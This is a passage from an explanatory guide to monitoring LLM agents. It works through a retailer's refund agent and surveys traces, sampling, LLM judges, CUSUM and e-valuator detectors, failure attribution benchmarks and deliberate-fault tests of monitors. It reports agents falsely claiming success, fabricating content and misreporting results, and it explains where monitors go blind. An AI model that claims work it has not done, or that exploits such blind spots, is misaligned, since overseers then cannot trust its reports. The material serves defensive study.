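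Only the ledger and the bank's records distinguish all four runs. The agent's message is the same in each. The tool results reveal the underpaid refund, but they are identical for the correct refund and the returned payment, because "accepted" means only that the payment service took the request. In the last run, the first payment went through but its confirmation was lost. The missing confirmation is a reason for suspicion, but the tool results would look the same if the first payment had failed and the customer had received exactly $80.

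The retailer also needs a source outside the run for the amount due. If the order lookup shows only one of three returned items, the payment service's response and the ledger will both match the agent's wrong amount. The retailer has to compare the payment with the warehouse's record of what came back to find the mistake. A refund above $200 also needs the supervisor's entry in the approval system, because the agent's statement that a supervisor agreed is only the agent's own report.

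Some outcomes arrive weeks later, as complaints or reversed payments. A customer who complains will quote an order number and has never seen a trace ID, so the retailer has to prepare the connection in advance:

1. When the payment service creates a refund, it returns a refund number, and the agent's program stores that number and the order number in the trace.
2. The program also writes the trace ID into the refund's entry in the ledger.
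3. When a complaint or reversal arrives, the support system looks up the order or refund number, finds the trace ID, and adds the outcome as a new, dated record linked to the trace. It leaves the original trace as it was.

This works only while the trace exists. If the retailer deletes traces after 30 days and a customer notices the missing $72 after 40, the retailer learns that the run failed but can no longer look up why. A run that nobody complained about should stay in the records as "outcome unknown", not as a success.

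### Keeping the evidence intact

Stored evidence can still lose its value before it reaches the person who needs it. Several of Wu's incidents happened this way, and they suggest some rules for designing an agent's records.

Each layer of software that handles an error should add its own description and pass the earlier ones along unchanged, so that the original cause is preserved. Suppose a bank rejects a refund with the message "account closed". If the payment service replaces this with "payment failed", and the agent's tool replaces that with "tool error", an engineer sees only "tool error". OpenTelemetry's error type is a short label from a small set of values, with "_OTHER" as the fallback for anything the software did not expect. It is suited to counting errors but does not replace the original message.

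Diagnostic messages should use a separate channel from the data the agent works with. Wu's assistant reported a platform crisis because error text had ended up among its findings. The agent still has to know when a tool fails, or it will rely on a result that does not exist. The tool should return a fixed status, such as "failed, no data", and send the technical details to the log.

A tool should return one result when it searches and finds nothing, and a different result when it isn't allowed to search. For example, suppose a refund agent checks whether the customer has already received a refund for the order before paying. If it lacks permission to read the refund table and the tool returns an empty list, the agent will conclude that there was no earlier refund and may pay twice.

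The people who watch the agent face the same ambiguity, because an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains this problem and describes a chain of services in which every service stays available while one transfer between them drops events. The refund desk can detect such losses by counting both the requests it receives and the runs in the trace store. If 10,000 requests came in and the store holds 9,400 runs, 600 are missing, and a low error rate among the 9,400 doesn't show whether those 600 succeeded.

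Finally, alerts should not depend on the system they monitor. If the refund agent's server also sends the alerts, a crash of that server stops them. A common solution is a separate service, run on other equipment, that calls an engineer if it doesn't receive a message from the server every hour. To avoid the weakness of Azure's heartbeats, the server should send this message only after it has matched the past hour's refunds against the ledger.

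### Which traces to keep

Companies with heavy traffic usually store only a fraction of their traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that a sample is enough to observe a system if the large majority of requests finish at normal speed without errors. Such a sample is enough to observe common behavior but not rare failures.

Suppose 10 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly refund runs (0.1%) fail, and the software keeps a random 1% of traces. The chance of keeping at least one failed run's trace in a given week is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, so the retailer would wait around ten weeks, on average, to get one. To raise that weekly chance to 95%, it would have to keep 26% of all traces.

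Simple sampling decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, so the decision can depend on the requested model or the server's address but not on the result. Tail sampling waits until the run is over and applies rules to the whole trace. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* shows a typical configuration, which holds traces for 30 seconds, keeps those with an error status or a duration above five seconds, and samples the rest.

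These rules suit web pages better than agents. The refund run above took 9.4 seconds, so the five-second rule would keep nearly every run, healthy or not. If the retailer raised the limit to 30 seconds, the underpaid refund would be neither slow nor marked as an error, so it would be left to random sampling, with the same 1% chance of being kept as before.

Sampling can also leave traces incomplete. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* warns that three services can each implement "we sample 10%" differently. If each service decides independently, only one run in a thousand has a complete trace. To avoid this, the first service can pass its decision along in the same header as the trace ID, or every service can calculate the decision from the trace ID with the same formula.

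A better rule for the refund desk is to keep traces by outcome. The retailer keeps every run in which the amount paid differs from the amount due, a required approval is missing, or a complaint or reversal arrives later. It also needs a random sample of the remaining runs, because some failures will match none of these criteria. Suppose the agent fails in 400 of its 10,000 weekly runs, and the criteria pick out 300 of those failures and no other runs. A 1% sample of the other 9,700 runs holds 97 traces, and on average one of them is a failure. Each sampled trace stands for 100 runs, so one failure would suggest about 100 missed failures, although an estimate from a single case is very rough. The retailer has to record why it kept each trace. Otherwise an analyst who finds 301 failures among 397 stored traces might conclude that the agent fails three times out of four.

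Choosing which traces to keep by their outcomes requires holding all of them until the outcomes are known, which takes weeks for complaints. The refund desk produces few enough traces to do this. OpenSearch's example is set up for 1,000 new traces a second, a rate at which the desk's 10,000 weekly traces would arrive in ten seconds. If a full trace takes up 200 kilobytes, the desk's traces come to 2 gigabytes a week, or about 100 gigabytes a year. The retailer doesn't need to sample to save storage, and it would lose most of its evidence if it sampled as large websites do.

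Privacy is the more serious problem. Traces from a refund desk contain names, addresses and whatever else customers write, and they can also contain secrets that nobody meant to record. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank where a program was started with a password in its command line. OpenTelemetry's tool for Java programs copied the whole command line onto every span, and the spans went to an outside vendor. Kröhling's company sells software for finding such leaks, so the claim that they are frequent needs support from other sources, but they are plausible wherever instrumentation copies data automatically.

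OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message content unless a developer asks for it, while AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs unless a developer turns that off. Either default can be wrong for the refund desk. Nobody can check whether a reply misstated the refund policy without the content, but recording all of it lets every engineer who can open a trace read the customers' letters.

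The retailer can store the two kinds of data separately. It keeps a short record of every run for years, with the amounts, the approval, the versions and the identifiers. The text of the messages goes into a second store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. The short record is enough to find an underpaid or unapproved refund, but investigating a misleading reply requires the text. In 2025, privacy rules kept Anthropic's engineers from reading conversations they needed, which suggests agreeing in advance on who may read the text and when.

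### Logs in code that AI agents write

AI coding agents increasingly write the programs that connect an agent to its tools, including the lines that record errors. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether such code reveals its own faults when written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The first experiment tested how well the models could restore logging statements, which record what a program does, after they were deleted from 1,223 pieces of code from 18 projects. Each model received two scores from 0 to 1, one for putting statements in the right places and one for recording the right content. Without any hint about logging, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for placement and 0.36 for content. When explicitly asked to improve observability, it wrote more than twice as many statements, but its content score fell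 to 0.26 because most of the additions recorded things the original programmers had not. When given examples from the same file instead, it scored 0.38 for content.

The content score counts shared words, so a useful message worded differently scores badly. The programmers also had the benefit of hindsight, since they had refined many of the human originals after real failures.

The second experiment is closer to the retailer's problem. Each model wrote complete systems of cooperating services from 200 specifications. The researchers ran the systems, sent them traffic, and injected 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a slow network or a wrong clock. They planned 1,615 faults per model. A fault counted as exposed if the logs contained at least one explicit sign of it, such as a message that the database had refused a connection. Ordinary request records did not count.

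| Model | Systems that ran | Faults exposed | Among systems that ran | With written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 14.0% | 20.6% | 16.5% |

The fourth column is the fairer measure because the third includes systems that never ran and so could not log anything. The last column again covers all planned faults and shows the effect of guidance distilled from about 200 code changes in which experienced engineers diagnosed and repaired real failures.

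Faults that produce their own error message appeared in the logs most often. The logs showed signs of the fault in 27% of cases where a service the program depended on returned an error, and in 1.3% of cases where the clock was shifted. In one example of a shifted clock, the system kept logging requests with normal success codes, and nothing in the logs showed that the clock was wrong.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. Some injected faults may have done no harm, and a clock error that affects nothing hardly needs logging. Tao and colleagues searched the logs for expected signs, so they may have missed unusual but valid ones, and they left out traces and metrics. They also injected no faults into systems written by people, so the experiment cannot show that human programmers do better. Newer models than the three tested are available. Still, the gap is large, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's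 logs exposed the most faults although it was the weakest at restoring human-written logs, so code that looks well instrumented may not reveal much when something breaks.

For the refund desk, this means specifying the fields instead of asking a coding agent for "good logging". *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind that OpenTelemetry has been testing. A team of agents proposes a plan and writes the instrumentation, a program called Weaver checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. The automatic check can catch a missing or misnamed field, but a reviewer has to trace "amount paid" back to its source, because the check does not show whether the number came from the payment service or from the agent's own message.

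## Detecting a failed run

The refund desk produces 10,000 traces a week, far more than its staff can read, so a monitor has to pick out the failed runs. No monitor catches every kind of failure, so the right one for a desk depends on how its agent's runs fail.

### How runs go wrong

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used list of 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from a close study of 150 traces. Their full collection has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent software frameworks.

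| Group | Some of its failure modes | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | The agent looks up the same order six times |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | One agent finds three returned items and tells the paying agent about one |
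| Task verification | Stopping too early, skipping checks, checking incorrectly | The agent "confirms" a payment by rereading its own message |

A common failure mode isn't always a useful warning sign. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and compared their failed runs with their successful ones. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones, so an alarm on repetition would go off in most successful runs. Incorrect verification was a much better warning sign, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

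A company can learn its agent's main kinds of failure from a few dozen examples, but finding the rare kinds takes many more. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories and 26 more specific kinds. On average, a random sample of 50 runs contained all 11 categories and 81% of the specific kinds, but finding 99% of the specific kinds took 2,000 runs. Misread tool output, which could lead an agent to read $80 as $8, was among the rarest.

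### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it reads | What it needs in advance | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or state check | Recorded facts, such as amounts and approvals | Somebody to write the rule | Failures that no rule covers |
| LLM judge | The text of the trace | Instructions for the judge | Confident false claims |
| Anomaly detector | Measurements of each step | A set of healthy runs | A wrong number in a normal-looking run |
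| Activation monitor | The numbers inside the agent's model | Access to the model, and healthy runs | Failures that barely change the model's internal state |

Fixed checks are the best choice when the correct result can be worked out from the records. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compared these checks with an anomaly detector on tasks where an agent gathered figures and reported a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results, and another verified whether the agent had made every call the task required.

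| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 healthy runs |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Anomaly detector | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the two together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Sixty-four healthy runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. The checks also treat tool output as correct, so they miss it when a tool returns a wrong but plausible price.

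Where no rule fits, the retailer can use an LLM judge. Dubey found that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of runs in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The anomaly detector caught all the corrupted-content runs in the same collection, so the two monitors can complement each other.

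Judges did worse on false success, where the agent claims to have finished something it has not done. Advani compared monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random failed run a higher suspicion score than a random successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Across five judges and five sets of instructions, no score exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task.

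Advani also reports that when staff review the 10% of runs each method flags, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison overstates the gap, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, against about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and it still favors the classifier. However, the classifier needs labeled failures from the same domain. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

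Activation monitors use a language model's activations, which are the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes text. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) recorded these numbers just before each of the agent's actions. They calculated the average and usual spread of each number in successful runs, and scored a new run by the step that lay furthest from those averages. They tested this on 660 simulated airline and retail conversations handled by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

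| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| LLM judge | 0.43 |

Counting steps does almost as well as reading activations here, so a new monitor should have to beat such simple measures before anyone claims that it understands the run. The judge in the table, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, called 99% of the runs failures, so it is a poor example of a model used as a judge. The test is also unusual because only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. The activation monitor's score fell to 0.62 on failures without any tool error, in a slightly different set of runs. A retailer that rents its model through a provider's interface usually can't see the activations.

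### CUSUM: adding up small surprises

A run can go wrong without any single step looking strange. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting small but persistent changes. Dubey's anomaly detector uses it in five stages:

1. The monitor turns each step into a list of numbers that describe the text the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and the action it took.
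2. A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Dubey fits it on healthy runs only, so it learns what normally comes next.
3. The monitor measures how far the actual step differs from the prediction, and expresses this surprise relative to its usual size in healthy runs. A surprise of 0 is average.
4. It adds the surprise to a running sum after subtracting a fixed allowance.
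5. It raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold.

If *z_t* is the surprise at step *t* and *κ* the allowance, the sum is

*S_t* = max(0, *S_{t−1}* + *z_t* − *κ*), with *S_0* = 0.

The allowance keeps ordinary variation from adding up. The floor at zero keeps a long stretch of normal steps from pushing the total so far below zero that it would hide a later failure. In this example, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.

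| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The monitor raises the alarm at step 7, although no single surprise exceeds 1.5. Dubey sets the threshold by running the monitor on more healthy runs and choosing a level that only a small share of them, such as 5%, ever reach. The monitor also keeps a separate sum for each of the three groups of numbers and raises an alarm if any sum crosses the threshold, so that normal readings in two groups do not hide a change in the third.

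The full study covers 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey caused most of the failures on purpose and therefore knows when each of those began. Detection varied widely by kind of failure across nine collections of runs.

| Failure introduced | Share caught, by collection |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of the five collections that had it |
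| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document from a tool | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detected failures well when the agent's behavior changed, but poorly when only the content was wrong. After Dubey added measurements that compare each tool result with the request, detection of content failures rose from 28% to 59% overall.

CUSUM also works better when a run continues for many steps after the failure begins. Dubey compared the full detector with a simple one that judges each step separately. The full detector caught 9 percentage points more failures when three steps or fewer remained after the failure began, and 40 points more when nine or more remained. In a collection of runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start. The detector caught 4.8% of failures in that collection at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, which is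 no better than flagging runs at random. The refund run in the trace above has three model calls and two tool calls, so CUSUM would have few steps to add up.

What counts as "normal" is also specific to one setup. Dubey fitted the detector to one model's runs and applied it to another model doing the same tasks. It raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53. After refitting on the second model's healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.89. Refitting takes under two seconds of computing, but each time the retailer changes the model, it would first have to collect new runs that it knows are healthy.

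### E-valuator: a running evidence score

A monitor that checks a run after every step can raise a false alarm at each one. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of healthy runs. The retailer can't divide a 5% false-alarm allowance for the whole run among the steps in advance, because it doesn't know how many steps the agent will take. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a running evidence score that starts at 1 and changes after every step.

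Their method needs a verifier, which is any model that scores the run so far after each step. An LLM judge can serve as one. Let *p*₁ be the probability of seeing a given sequence of verifier scores in a run that will succeed, and *p*₀ the probability of seeing it in a run that will fail. After step *t*, the evidence score is

*M_t* = *p*₀(*s*₁, …, *s_t*) / *p*₁(*s*₁, …, *s_t*).

Suppose the verifier marks every step as either "fine" or "doubtful", independently of earlier marks. It marks 20% of steps as doubtful in healthy runs and 60% in failing ones. A doubtful mark then multiplies the evidence score by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a fine mark multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In a healthy run, the average multiplier is

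0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,

so the expected score does not grow, however long the run lasts. In a failing run, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, so the expected score doubles with every step.

In healthy runs, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the probabilities are. The average is the sum of each multiplier *p*₀/*p*₁ weighted by its probability *p*₁. The *p*₁ cancels, leaving the sum of the *p*₀, which is always 1. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

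Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a score can get high by chance. If a score is never negative, starts at 1 and does not grow in expectation, then

P(*M_t* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games, never goes into debt, and stops on reaching $20. Because the games are fair, the gambler's average final amount cannot exceed $1. If the gambler reaches $20 with probability *p*, those cases contribute 20*p* dollars to the average. So 20*p* is at most 1, which means *p* is at most 5%, however many games are played. In the same way, a monitor that raises an alarm when the evidence score reaches 20 will flag at most 5% of healthy runs, even if it checks after every step. In the example above, three doubtful marks at the start of a run bring the score to 27 and set off the alarm.

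In practice, nobody knows *p*₀ and *p*₁ exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from labeled runs. For each step, they train a simple classifier to estimate the probability *g_t* that the run will succeed, given the verifier's scores so far. If *π* is the share of all runs that succeed, the estimated evidence score is

*M_t* = (1 − *g_t*)/*g_t* × *π*/(1 − *π*).

An estimated score may grow in healthy runs, in which case Ville's inequality no longer applies and the threshold 1/*α* is not safe. The researchers therefore take a separate set of successful runs and record the highest score each one reached. They use these maximums to choose a threshold that, with a stated confidence, at most a share *α* of future healthy runs will exceed. For *α* = 5% and 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises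 an alarm.

Tests of the method used three agents and six collections of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the tests allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score, uncorrected | 60% | 84% |
| Evidence score with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
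| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator: evidence score with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught more failures than any other method that stayed within the limit. It can also save money by ending runs early when they are likely to fail. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the computation, while the alternatives that used the verifier's score directly needed more than 98% of the computation for similar accuracy.

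A limit of 40% is far too high for the refund desk, where a false-alarm rate of 31% would interrupt about 3,000 correct refunds a week. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it, so the retailer still has to measure the detection rate. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

A simpler design may work equally well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below one fixed level, calibrated on labeled examples. On MATH, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, the stricter version of this rule caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold. It flagged them about halfway through the solution, earlier than E-valuator did. On two collections of harmful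 conversations, the rule caught more in one and E-valuator caught more in the other.

These results conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score caught fewer than half as many failures on HotpotQA and was slower on MATH. The two teams used different verifiers, which may explain much of the difference. Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only for the failures a monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the slow, difficult cases can look faster than it is.

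The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between the two designs. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specialized verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50% at a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%. A retailer with limited time should improve the verifier before refining the statistical method.

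### Naming the step at fault

An engineer who learns that a run failed still has to find out what to fix. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* separates the questions of whether an agent failed, why it failed, and when the failure became inevitable. Failure attribution, the search for the agent and step responsible, has proved much harder than detection.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains failed runs by groups of agents and labels the agent and step at fault in each. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Dubey cites these figures as evidence that the task is difficult. *AgenTracer*, which introduced a model trained for this task, reported that the accuracy of general reasoning models was mostly below 10%. Later systems have reportedly scored much higher.

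Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step of a run, without reading the run. On three sets of failed airline and retail runs, the rule was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Their own method, which names the step with the most unusual activations, was correct 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. A GPT-4o judge also did worse than the rule on all three sets.

The rule succeeds because of how Naagarajan and Streif had to label the runs. They replayed each failed run to find the decisive step, the earliest action after which the correct final state was out of reach. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 (11%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon. For example, the refund agent might look up an order, explain the policy and say goodbye without issuing the refund. No step made the refund impossible, since the agent could have issued it at any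 time before the end. For such runs, the researchers by convention labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. When they scored only the failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule based on position did little better than chance.

An accuracy of 60% could therefore reflect real skill on one benchmark and be worse than a blind rule on another. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method's accuracy exceeds that of the best rule that uses only position, and they applied this correction to published results on the two parts of Who&When.

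| Part of Who&When | Best rule based on position | Best result in the original benchmark | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 runs by automatically generated systems | 16% (always the first step) | 25% | 52% |
| 58 runs by hand-built systems | 12% (always the last step) | 9% | 29% |

Six of the ten published results examined were clearly better than the rule. The original benchmark's best results were not clearly better, and its best result on the hand-built systems scored below the rule. So some systems have real skill at attribution, but a reader cannot tell which ones from the raw scores.

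Many failures also have no single step at fault. In TRAIL, another benchmark, 81% of the 143 traces contain more than one labeled error, with an average of four per trace. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that LLM judges disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same answer and definitions. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to Who&When, avoids this ambiguity by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and then introducing a fault. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. However, artificial faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

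Repairing a run doesn't always require knowing which step was at fault. When one of Dubey's checks flagged a run, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step, told it which check had failed, and let it continue. This repaired 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again from the same point. Across all 120 runs in the test, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%. At the refund desk, the check has to run before the payment call, because returning the agent to an earlier step doesn't recover money it has already sent.

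### When few runs fail

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 weekly refund runs fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy runs. It flags 90 of the 100 failed runs and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real.

In general, if *π* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

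*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

This share is the monitor's precision. For the same monitor, it depends heavily on how often the agent fails.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 4% | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

As an agent improves and fails less often, a smaller share of a monitor's alarms are real, even if the monitor stays the same. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of precision in use. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, 87% of the runs had failed, and 98% of the alarms from their combined monitor were real. They calculate that, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 25% of alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

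At five minutes per alarm, an employee would spend about 49 hours a week reviewing 585 alarms, including 41 hours on refunds that the agent handled correctly. If 1% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. Fixed checks come closest to this rate, so it makes sense to use them first and keep statistical monitors for failures that no rule covers.

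The retailer could also send the 585 alarms to a second monitor and review only those that both monitors flag. If the second monitor has the rates Dubey measured for the LLM judge (about 55% detection and 5% false alarms) and the two monitors make mistakes independently, about 75 alarms remain, and two-thirds of them are real. But the pair catches only about 50 of the 100 failures. The true number could be lower, because Dubey's judge and anomaly detector tended to catch different kinds of failure, and requiring both monitors to agree discards any failure that only one of them catches.

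## Finding out whether a monitor works

If the refund desk's monitor raises no alarm for a month, the agent may have made none of the mistakes the monitor is meant to detect, or the monitor may have stopped working in the first week. The retailer can't tell which without somebody testing the monitor on a failure it should catch.

### Deliberate-fault tests

In a deliberate-fault test, an engineer breaks something on purpose, checks whether the monitor raises an alarm, and then undoes the damage. At the refund desk, the engineer could use a test account to refund $8 on an order where $80 is due. If no alarm follows, the monitor is broken or never covered that failure.

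A test of this kind exposed the 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant. Each check was a short piece of code in a configuration file. The program that ran the checks looked for the code under one field name, but these 67 had it under another. The program therefore found no code to run and recorded a pass each time. This went on for months, until the operators added a new check and planted a violation to test it. The new check passed anyway, and when the operators looked for the reason, they found the 67.

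A test should plant the fault in the monitored system rather than in the monitor's input. One of the assistant's alerts searched a log for a phrase that would mean no language model was available. Wu found that the monitored program had never written that phrase, but the alert had passed its test because the test supplied it. The engineer at the refund desk should therefore make a wrong payment rather than give the monitor a made-up record of one.

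*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes similar trouble at a healthcare practice, where an operator without programming training had coding agents build the business software. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if only 90 of 100 checks had returned one and all 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%. The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and she began recreating specific failures to confirm that the tests caught them.

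The practice's most damaging monitor classified long-running jobs as failed and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted operations. A deliberate-fault test would not have revealed this problem. The engineer also needs to test a monitor on healthy jobs to check that it doesn't flag them or try to repair them.

One successful test shows only that the monitor worked that day. If the retailer plants one underpayment every morning and receives the alarm for it, a day with no other alarms means the monitor was running and found nothing else.

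### Wu's automated observer

In October 2026, Wu described an attempt to automate the work of the human reader who had noticed most of the assistant's earlier silent failures. Once a day, a program called the observer scans the assistant's digests for five fixed signals, which Wu derived from past incidents.

| Signal | What the observer looks for |
|---|---|
| Leaked errors | Error codes or retry messages in text meant for the user |
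| Overconfidence | Blogs or social media introduced with phrases like "research shows" |
| Known fabrications | Exact phrases that the assistant once invented |
| Forced comparisons | Claims that one thing is "essentially" another, without an evidence label |
| Empty structure | Repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them |

If a signal fires, an LLM judge reads the text and must support its verdict with exact quotations. The program searches the text for each quotation and discards any it cannot find. If none remain, it treats the text as clean. Wu added this rule after the observer, having read only a sample of an intact text, reported that the text had been cut off.

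Wu tested the idea against 24 labeled incidents. Only 3 were fully within the observer's view, and 5 were partly within it. The other 16 had left no text for it to read, for example because a job had never been scheduled. Wu built a small set of test texts from the incidents in view and added healthy texts and new kinds of fabrication.

| Texts | Flagged by the fixed signals |
|---|---|
| Known patterns of failure | 6 of 6 |
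| Healthy texts | 0 of 4 |
| New patterns of failure | 0 of 4 |

For each of the six known patterns, Wu also switched off the signal that had caught it and confirmed that the text was no longer flagged. The new patterns included an invented conference acceptance, which contains no error code or telltale phrase. Wu hopes the LLM judge will catch such cases, but the judge runs only after a signal has fired, so in normal operation it would not have run on those four texts.

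### Criteria fixed in advance

The people who build a monitor usually also decide when to trust it, and they want it to succeed. Wu borrowed a remedy from experimental science, where researchers commit to their rules before they see the data. The observer began in shadow mode, in which its findings appeared in a report but had no effect on quality scores or alerts. Before reading the shadow data, the operators set three conditions for going live:

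1. No false alarm that would keep recurring remains unrepaired.
2. The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or has raised no alarms at all.
3. Days without alarms cost almost no calls to a language model.

In a trial run just before the shadow period, about ten sources repeated star ratings, and the observer misclassified the ratings as filler. The operators corrected this the same day. There were no alarms in the 26 days from 30 June to 25 July, and the observer then went live.

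An observer that had stopped working would also have met all three conditions. Wu argues that a quiet monitor adds no noise when it goes live, and that waiting for it to catch something could take forever. These are good reasons to switch the monitor on, but not to rely on it. A stricter second condition would require the operators to plant faults during the shadow period and the observer to catch a stated number of them.

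On 31 July, a few days into the live period but before reading its data, the operators also fixed the rules for analyzing it. They planned 14 days, but the rules excluded one and another was lost because the computer was off. The observer raised no alarms in the remaining 12 days. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were real, was therefore zero divided by zero, which Wu reports as "undefined". Under the rules, the operators could not describe the quiet period as a success. By 5 October the observer had recorded another 56 live days, also without an alarm.

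On 18 August the user noticed that a nightly digest contained an invented credibility label and presented a social-media source as industry practice. None of the five signals could detect either mistake, so the operators added a sixth.

The observer also produced ten silent failures of its own.

| Kind of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missed problems | It scanned only three disabled jobs for five days; its outdated list of failure codes would have made a day of total failure look clean; it would have recorded "ok" on a day when its report was lost |
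| False accusations | It called an intact text cut off; it twice accused a working duplicate filter |
| No effect | The switch for going live was not connected; on the first live day, its findings arrived too late to affect the scores |
| Corrupted records | It saved previews as real results; its tests added fake failures to the real history for about two months; it showed the judge's confidence that a text was fine as confidence that it was faulty |

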